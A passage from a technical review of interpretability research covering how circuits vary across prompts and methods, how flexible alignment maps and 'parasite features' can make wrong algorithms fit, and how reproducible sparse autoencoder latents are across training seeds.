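Li and Subramani repeated the study with another scoring method, relevance patching, and found the same contrast between components and neurons. But the two methods often chose different components, and the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 0.23 for the two methods applied to the same task, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG applied to two different tasks.

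In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents were about as task-specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt. In OLMo-2-1B, a model with published checkpoints, component reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined.

### One task, several circuits

Neurons might vary so much from prompt to prompt because the model solves different examples of a task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that the usual procedure for finding circuits would hide this. The procedure averages each connection's score over all the examples and keeps the connections with the highest averages, so it always returns one circuit, however many mechanisms the model uses.

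To demonstrate the problem, they mixed two tasks in equal parts. One was addition, and in the other the model read a list of which object was in which box and then had to name the object in one of them. They looked for a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B containing 5% of the model's connections. On their scale, a faithfulness of 1 matches the full model, and 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated.

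| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was mostly two circuits side by side. Of its connections, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. This can't be seen from its faithfulness, which looks excellent on both tasks.

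Rai and colleagues next looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the difficulty or the subject matter but not the relation between question and answer. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested whether it worked on other variants of the same task.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
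|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, but about three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the total mostly reflects that task. Rai and colleagues also counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be mild, but others were clearly large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on prompts that asked about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

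One-way transfer can mean that one mechanism contains the other. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for adding two numbers did not handle sums of three. One-way transfer can also mean that two different mechanisms partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Every pair transferred in both directions on the repeated sequences, which are the standard test for induction circuits.

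To address this, they propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the examples before looking for circuits. They score every connection separately for each example and keep a list of the connections that account for 99% of the total score. These lists can have around a million entries, so they compress each one to 20 numbers. They then group examples with similar lists using k-means, a standard clustering method, and run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

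Clustering produced seven groups on a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, and none of the groups mixed the two tasks. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and random grouping produced a similar boundary in only two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Within tasks, the researchers also had to specify the number of groups.

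This lets the researcher rely less on the template and more on the data, because she no longer assumes that her idea of a task matches a single mechanism. She still has to choose the collection of prompts, trust the scores, and work out what the examples in a group have in common.

### The same heads with different inputs

Even a small change in wording can change the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, first tried to remove differences caused by the method. EAP-IG gives every step between the two inputs equal weight, even if most of the change in activation happens in one step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 while the gradient is 2, then by 0.1 while the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 1, by the average gradient, 1, and gets 1. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each change by its own gradient and gets 1.8, which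 is closer to the real effect. Across new samples of prompts with the same wording, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and often more stable.

Circuits for the same task still differed with the wording of the prompt. The researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The wordings fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wording also affected the circuits in Pythia-160M and for two other tasks. In one case, a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs when the researchers patched it in another sentence.

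People can phrase a task in endless ways, so the researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. They also tested the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained, to see whether sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all wordings of a task. The circuits for different wordings overlapped more in sparser models, but overlap between different tasks increased by a similar amount.

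The researchers infer that models use redundant algorithms. But their overlap scores only compare which connections matter, and a model could carry out the same algorithm through different connections. Deciding between these explanations requires examining what the connections carry.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method for this, ACC++. Before normalisation, the weight that a head gives to source token s from destination token d depends on the score

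x_dᵀΩx_s, where Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here x_d and x_s are the two activations, and Ω is a matrix built from the head's query and key weights. Each pair of directions u and v raises the score when the destination has a large component along u and the source has a large component along v. ACC++ splits the output of every earlier component along these directions, then removes the most influential pieces until the head no longer attends to the source. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention.

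One study traced circuits for indirect-object sentences with the names in both orders and in 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by wording.

The same name mover head appears in both GPT-2 clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. These labels are suggestive at best, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, had a label that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text.

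The pattern also holds across languages. In the multilingual model mGPT, English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task used many of the same heads, but some signals were specific to each language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare. A researcher who knows the name mover head from a published GPT-2 circuit may well find one when the prompt is in Spanish, but would still have to work out why it attends to the right name.

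### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Unlike these overlap scores, Sun and Toneva's measure can compare models with different numbers of layers and heads. Sun and Toneva first checked it on networks compiled from known programs.

To compare models A and B, they make a variant of A by changing only parts outside its circuit for the task, so the variant should still use A's algorithm. They then test whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's or to B's, measured by how well a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other. They repeat the comparison starting from B. A model's own variant should be the closer match only about half the time if A and B use the same algorithm, and nearly every time if they use different ones.

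The final score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s is how often a model's own variant was closer, with two comparisons per round. Over ten rounds, s = 20 gives a congruity of 0, s = 18 gives 0.2, and s = 10 gives 1.

Sun and Toneva applied this to indirect objects in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with what Merullo's and Tigges's groups had found by hand. According to this measure, the largest Pythia model uses the same algorithm as the 160-million-parameter one, so researchers could study the smaller model and apply the result to the larger. In two unexplained exceptions, a small Pythia model scored as fairly similar to a GPT-2 model.

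The measure doesn't replace circuit discovery, because Sun and Toneva needed the published circuits to know which parts they could change. Models in the same family also share training data and a basic design, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The results on compiled networks partly reduce this concern, since variants of the same program scored high even when their architectures differed.

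Sun and Toneva used the same measure within one model, comparing how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and noticeably higher for tokens that end a sentence or close a bracket or quotation. For articles and prepositions, it was no different from the average. GPT-2 may therefore reuse some of its processing of grammar when it predicts punctuation, though this is far from explaining next-token prediction.

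### Induction in protein models

Some of the best evidence for a recurring motif comes from outside language. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and many contain a segment that occurs twice, often with mutations that make the copies differ. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a hidden amino acid in one of the copies. Both models were right at least 99% of the time when the copies were identical and about 79% when they differed.

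The researchers used a version of EAP-IG to look for circuits and sorted the 149 attention heads that reliably appeared in ESM-3's circuit by their behaviour. Of these, 99 attended to positions at a fixed distance, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and the remaining seven were induction heads. In the middle layers, the induction heads attend from the hidden position to the matching position in the other copy and raise the score of the amino acid they find there. Earlier heads and neurons supply the information that lines up the two copies.

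The language template therefore correctly describes the central step but doesn't cover everything the model needs when the copies differ. Some early neurons are active on groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, such as isoleucine and valine. These groups resemble the ones biologists use to compare sequences. Other neurons are active inside repeats and often push the output away from the correct answer.

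The circuit for inexact copies also worked on exact ones, but not the other way round, much as the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two. The two models differed even though they are related. ESM-3, which was also trained on protein structure, had neurons for amino acids that disrupt helices, while ESM-C, trained only on sequences, had none.

Pomerants and colleagues defined the neuron categories in advance and acknowledge that they may have missed other behaviour. They also chose a task that involves copying, so the result shows that induction recurs where copying is useful, but not that most of what protein models do resembles anything in language models.

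### What has to match

The results so far suggest that whether a mechanism recurs depends on how finely researchers describe it. The broadest descriptions recur almost automatically. In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) divide all components into those that transform information and those that mostly pass it on, and they find both kinds in the indirect-object circuit and in a circuit for acronyms. But every component must be one or the other, so this template rules out very little. It also classes name movers as transforming information, although Wang and colleagues found that they copy names.

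Fineness is only part of the explanation. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained transformers with three layers and one head per layer. The two heads of an induction circuit could therefore be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three versions appeared, and the random starting weights determined which one a model learned. An overlap score would treat them as different circuits because no two versions use the same pair of heads, even though the parts have the same roles and the same relation to each other in all three.

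Musat and colleagues found that nearly all the learning in a two-layer model took place along four directions in the weights. Three make up the induction circuit, with one each for the roles of looking back, matching and copying, and the fourth memorises which tokens usually go together. So a description can be as fine as a single direction in the weights and still recur, as long as it doesn't specify which layers contain the parts.

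Their analysis also gives a possible reason why induction is so common. Memorised pairs are easier to learn, and once the model has them, the training signal for induction shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r)v

of its original size. Here r is the share of rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and v is the share of common tokens followed by something other than their usual partner. If both are 0.1, the signal falls to 0.19 of its original strength. Induction therefore develops faster in data with many rare tokens and unusual pairings, and also when the same pair appears several times in one text. Ordinary text has all of these properties, which may be why separately trained language models learn the same motif. The proof assumes simplified data and attention-only networks, so it can't establish this for commercial models.

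The motif still doesn't fully describe the weights. In a harder task, the model had to follow two links, for instance from A to B and then from B to C. The circuits that Musat and colleagues recovered included a few directions that the standard pattern doesn't need and that a search for whole heads would have missed. These directions reduced attention to irrelevant tokens and slightly improved accuracy.

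The case for templates is therefore strongest for small motifs that specify what the parts do and how they connect. A complete circuit for a task is a less reliable template. It may carry over to a larger model in the same family, as the circuit for identifying indirect objects does in Pythia, but fail in the same model when the order of two names changes. The case for new descriptions is stronger for neurons, SAE latents and the signals between heads, because researchers still have to find most of these anew for each model and kind of prompt.

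## Does a good fit show that the network works that way?

A template is worth applying to another network only if the first network works as the template describes. For a whole algorithm, the main evidence is a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. But researchers usually search for the alignment map with the highest score, and a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit, so even a wrong algorithm can score high.

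### A map for every algorithm

An alignment map has to be reversible so that, after a swap, researchers can turn the new coordinates back into an activation and run the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task gets a perfect fit score on any network that solves it.

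The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
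- The network solves the task.

The researchers also proved that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model may be unable to rank some tokens first, but it seems to hold in practice.

The network that adds three digits shows how the proof works. Suppose the algorithm is (a + b) + c, with a + b stored as S. The network has 1,000 possible inputs, so it has 1,000 ordinary activations at a given layer. The map can re-code them so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. For example, every coordinate could be 0.234 for the input 2, 3, 4 and 0.518 for the input 5, 1, 8.

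The researcher declares that the first coordinate stands for S. She copies its value from the source 5, 1, 8 into the base 2, 3, 4, which gives 0.518 in the first coordinate and 0.234 in all the others. No ordinary input produces this combination, so she can choose which activation the map turns it back into. From the combination, she can calculate the algorithm's prediction, (5 + 1) + 4 = 10. She picks an unused activation from which the network outputs 10, and does the same for every other combination. She can't run out of activations, because uncountably many lead to each answer and only countably many combinations need one.

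She could equally have chosen the algorithm a + (b + c) and mapped the same combination to an activation that produces 2 + (1 + 8) = 11. Both algorithms would get a perfect score, because the map does the addition and the network only converts the resulting activation into an answer. For algorithms with more steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem shows that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

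### Perfect scores in untrained networks

To find out how much this happens in practice, they repeated earlier DAS experiments with increasingly complex maps. The most flexible maps were small neural networks in which every step can be reversed.

In one experiment, a small network was trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares the objects within each pair fitted well in the first two layers and much worse in the third. A researcher would normally take this difference as evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it could no longer be used to locate the comparisons. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights.

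An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. According to the theorem, a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too, and the researchers found signs that the activations do encode the first object. They think their maps were too small to use this information. So learned maps can't yet fit every algorithm, but larger ones might.

The other main experiment used the indirect object identification (IOI) task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm records whether the last clause repeats the first name or the second, then outputs the other name.

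With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted models of every size, although only the two largest learned the task. IIA was 100% at every size when the weights were still random, and the fit was slightly worse for the small models after training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained network still produces different activations for different sentences, so a powerful map can presumably extract the names from them and use these to control the output.

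In the largest model, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which began to rise around step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map measures what the model has learned, but they say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

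The researchers call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If a network stores a variable along a curve, a linear map may miss it, and the researcher may wrongly reject the algorithm. A map flexible enough to find the curve may also fit algorithms that the network doesn't use. There is no accepted rule for how flexible the map should be. Researchers who used probes had the same argument years earlier, because a powerful probe can learn a concept from its training examples instead of finding it in the network. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

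### How a linear map can mislead

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the construction in the proof but doesn't guarantee a faithful result. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this using a language model with one added neuron. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output.

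Suppose another coordinate of the same activation makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. "The man next to the counter" might then give (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" might give (1, −0.5). The model correctly continues both with "is".

A rotation by 45 degrees describes each activation by the sum and the difference of its two coordinates, apart from a constant factor. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. The researcher replaces the man's sum with the woman's and keeps the man's difference, −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. This gives the activation (0, 0.5). The number coordinate has moved from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model now continues the man's sentence with "are". If the researcher instead puts the man's sum into the woman's activation, the number coordinate falls to −1.5 and the verb stays singular. The subject's gender seems to control the verb,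 although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The map has combined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. Real models have directions that record properties irrelevant to the task, although they don't contain neurons added for this purpose.

Other linear maps can do this more easily than rotations. When a researcher swaps one coordinate, the new activation is

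h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)]w,

where r is the direction from which the map reads and w is the direction along which it writes. In a rotation, r and w are the same. A general linear map can read along one direction, write along another and amplify the difference. If the gender neuron held only −0.1 or +0.1, a rotation of the two coordinates could raise the verb's number by at most 0.1, which isn't enough to change it. A map with r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5) would raise it by 5 × 0.2 = 1.

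The same map would also amplify small differences between two masculine subjects. The researchers' theorem for linear maps therefore requires the two groups of inputs to be far enough apart, and the inputs within each group similar enough, for the swap to change the output only when it should. They also prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

### Gender agreement and carrying the one

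They then looked for parasite features in ordinary models. For the first test, they invented an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, with an added linear step that affected two coordinates. Using these maps in Pythia-1B, they found swaps that made gender appear to control the verb. The maps worked more consistently across layers than plain rotations.

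The result also held in Qwen2-1.5B. At the best layer, swaps with the more flexible map made the predicted kind of verb about 17 times more likely relative to the other kind, compared with about 8 times for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the two methods had similar effects, at 12 and 13 times, possibly because rotations had found parasite features too.

Nobody would propose this rule for English, so the result is harmless in itself. A good fit is more likely to mislead when the algorithm is plausible. An interpretability benchmark from 2025 suggested that a model doing two-digit addition might store whether to carry a one. If so, a researcher could take the carry variable from 18 + 11, where it is off, and put it into 27 + 64, where it is on, and the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it, but the slightly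 more flexible maps succeeded.

To check whether this variable was real, the researchers moved activations around the plane found with the map and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answers changed along the other diagonal. In the plot for ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular subjects were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects were in the region that produces plural verbs.

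They also deleted the plane. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that the model hardly needs it, though other components might have compensated, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2.

In the most telling test, the researchers trained maps in which the carry changes the answer by a wrong amount, from 1 to 9, instead of the correct 10. All of them reached at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a one to carry, so the success with 10 is very weak evidence for a carry variable. Llama may still store the carry in some non-linear form.

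### An older dispute about illusions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a closely related problem in 2024, which they called an interpretability illusion. As Sutter and colleagues recount the dispute, this illusion also combines two directions. One distinguishes the inputs but lies in the model's null space, so changes along it don't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary on ordinary inputs but would change the output if activated. A swap along a direction between the two activates the dormant one. Makelov's group considered such a swap unfaithful because it exploits the null space.

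Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disagreed in a reply that same year. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.) They argued that a genuine representation can lie partly in the null space of later layers. Suppose a model represents a subject's number as (−0.5, −0.5) for singular and (0.5, 0.5) for plural, and later layers read only the second coordinate. A swap along the diagonal changes the model's own representation of number, even though one of the two coordinates is unused. Wu's group also suggested that some of the illusions might come from how researchers had evaluated the swaps.

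Parasite features make the null space less important to the argument, because the model may use the direction that distinguishes the inputs for some other task, and the direction that steers the output may be active on ordinary text. According to Sutter and colleagues, the combination is unfaithful because the two directions are causally unrelated in the model. This criterion seems better but harder to apply. The researchers admit that independence inside a network isn't easy to define. In the agreement task, they knew from English grammar that gender shouldn't affect the verb, but for the carry they needed several additional experiments.

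One could also check whether a swap produces activations that the model never produces by itself. This should work well against dormant directions, but it may miss parasite features, because the swapped activation can be close to ones that the model often produces on other inputs.

### Limiting the map in advance

Philosophers faced the same problem with brains and other physical systems. In the 1960s, some proposed that a system carries out a computation if its successive states can be mapped onto the computation's states. After a series of "triviality arguments", many philosophers concluded that this standard was too loose. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to tighten the standard, but they point out that researchers still have to decide which maps to allow.

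One of their examples resembles the task with two pairs of objects. A system has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the final answer, which it calculates directly from all four objects. Neither variable represents whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the two variables have the same value, so a reversible re-coding can replace the final-answer variable with that comparison. After the re-coding, the system has the same causal structure as one that compares each pair separately.

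They contrast this with a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons and no two groups overlap. In their small example network, one neuron holds x₁ − x₂ and another holds x₂ − x₁, with negative values set to zero. The two neurons have equal values only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so together they represent whether the inputs match, without any re-coding. Superposition makes such separate groups unlikely in a language model.

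In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues recommend using a linear map when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear. With this restriction, some results still count as evidence despite their theorem. For example, a linear map couldn't fit the IOI algorithm to the largest Pythia model before training, so its later success reflects a change in the model. But the score itself can't justify assuming linearity, and the restriction offers little protection against parasite features.

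Another way to limit the map is to first work out which coordinates belong together. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers methods that divide a representation into blocks, each with several coordinates for one concept. Earlier work showed that, under certain assumptions, such methods can identify the blocks but not the individual coordinates inside them. So two models might divide a representation into the same blocks but use different coordinates within each.

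They prove that this ambiguity is harmless if researchers always intervene on whole blocks. Any reversible re-coding within blocks, even a non-linear one, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. Moving the coordinates to new positions also preserves them, provided that researchers keep track of which concept each coordinate belongs to. Any other re-coding breaks at least one such abstraction.

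The paper's simplest example has two blocks of one bit each, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they don't, and y₂, which equals x₂. To set x₁ to 0, a researcher now has to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁ instead of setting one coordinate to a fixed value. Reading x₁ also requires both coordinates.

This result gives a principled reason to allow some non-linear maps and exclude others. If gender and verb number were in separate blocks, it would exclude the 45-degree rotation that mixes them, but it would not if they were in the same block. It also assumes that researchers have already found the right blocks, which nobody has shown for large language models. Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea in a small synthetic experiment, where interventions transferred between separately trained autoencoders roughly kept their intended effects.

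### New inputs, random networks and wrong algorithms

A researcher who can't justify a restriction in advance can still test the map after learning it. The non-linear maps for IOI worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Testing with new names therefore reveals when a map has learned the answers for particular names. Passing similar tests supports other results, such as the price comparison in Alpaca.

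Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every parasite feature. In another experiment, *Parasite Features* asked Llama for the overall sentiment of short reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", and trained a map to make the topic control the answer, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. On test sentences with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swaps between topics still made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. The map generalised because it had learned a real regularity in the activations, but Llama doesn't judge a breakfast negatively because it is food.

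Comparing the score with a random network's shows how well the map can fit a network that hasn't been trained. If both networks score 100%, the result doesn't show anything about what the trained one has learned. A large gap is more informative, but it probably can't rule out parasite features either, because they depend on a direction that reliably steers the output, and a trained network is more likely to have one.

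A better control for parasite features is to keep the trained network and change the algorithm, as the researchers did when they made the carry change the answer by 7. If the map fits a nonsensical algorithm just as well as the plausible one, the score doesn't support either. If only the plausible one fits, the researcher has a much stronger case for it, although she can test only the wrong algorithms she thinks of.

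### What the representation explains

These tests all concern the map. Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers should also consider what role a representation plays in the system, and that questions about which maps to allow are best examined together with generalisation and prediction. They discuss a view on which an internal state's causes and effects both determine what it represents. The gender neuron responds to the subject's gender but has no effects. The number coordinate affects the verb but doesn't normally respond to gender, so in an ordinary run nothing in the model carries information about gender to the verb.

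Meeting this standard requires evidence from runs without swaps. If gender controlled the verb, the model would sometimes write "The woman next to the counter are", and a competent model doesn't. Addition needs a subtler test, because the algorithm with a carry gives the same correct answers as the model. A researcher could look at the model's rare mistakes. If Llama stores the carry and sometimes gets it wrong, those answers should be off by exactly ten, and the supposed carry variable should have the wrong value on the same sums.

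Some non-linear descriptions may also meet the standard. Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, described Claude's character count as a curve, and they based their case on how the model's own attention heads use the curve rather than on a flexible map trained to fit an algorithm.

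## Are constructed units the network's own, and are they useful?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't involve a hypothesised algorithm, so there is no risk that an alignment map will make a wrong algorithm look right. But an SAE's dictionary also comes from a search, and that search starts from random numbers. If the latents belong to the network, a second search from different random numbers should find them again.

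A latent could pass that test without being useful to anyone, and a dictionary that changes between searches might still lead a researcher to something true.

### Training the same SAE twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. In a pair with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in the other.

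Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE might correspond to latent 30,000 in the other. Researchers therefore compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in the first SAE with a different one in the second, making the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once for the directions that the encoders read and once for the directions that the decoders write. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

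A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees. That is much closer than chance, since two random directions in a space with 512 dimensions have an average similarity of only about 0.035 if we ignore the sign. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the similarities also fell into a high group and a low group, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on that model from different seeds, shared 42% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This unmatched fraction fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. SAEs with larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while longer training raised the fraction. Earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, but they used smaller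 dictionaries and ReLU encoders, which turned out to be more consistent than TopK encoders.

Latents without a counterpart tended to get labels with lower scores, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, yet the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have seen a latent like it.

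Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Their experiment rules out treating any one SAE as a complete list, but the latents that recur across SAEs may still be the network's own.

### The same space with different axes

If one SAE has a latent that a second SAE lacks, the second may fail to capture part of the activation, or it may represent the same part with different directions. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latents in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as shared even though both sets can reconstruct every point in the plane.

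In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in roughly three quarters of the other SAEs. That is far more than the 30% for Llama, probably in part because the dictionaries were eight times smaller and the researchers compared only decoder directions.

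The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents of both kinds, removing four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Deleting the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

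As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied much the same space in each run. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents described the unstable latents in a second SAE nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. But by the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the activation's dimensions, so two runs would overlap to some extent by chance.

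An experiment on artificial data supports this explanation. The researchers generated 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. All 20 features were real, but the SAEs could recover only the plane containing them. The concepts on curves that Bhalla and colleagues studied could have a similar effect, since many different sets of latents can describe the same circle.

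Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way, but their results make it hard to dismiss unstable latents as noise. The results also suggest that a researcher may have good evidence that a subspace belongs to the network, but much weaker evidence that the particular directions her SAE learned in it do.

### Making latents recur

Some types of SAE are more consistent than others, but greater consistency involves a tradeoff. The table shows results from the GPT-2 experiments for SAEs with a similar number of active latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

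| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several limits at once | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In every column that matters, better reconstruction goes with less consistent latents. More training improves consistency only up to a point. With TopK, the unstable fraction was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

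Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off by combining training runs. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 latents most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. This method requires several training runs to produce one dictionary. The further training also made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that good reconstruction depends partly on the less stable directions.

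Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler remedy. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds, adding a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights to discourage large ones. Among latents still in use, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

However, in the SAEs with 40 active latents per token, the penalty also cut the number of latents in use from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to test this. They also point to another group's method, which repeatedly retrains an SAE and keeps only the latents that matter most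 for prediction. It ended with a core of 197 latents out of 65,000.

### Is there a right size?

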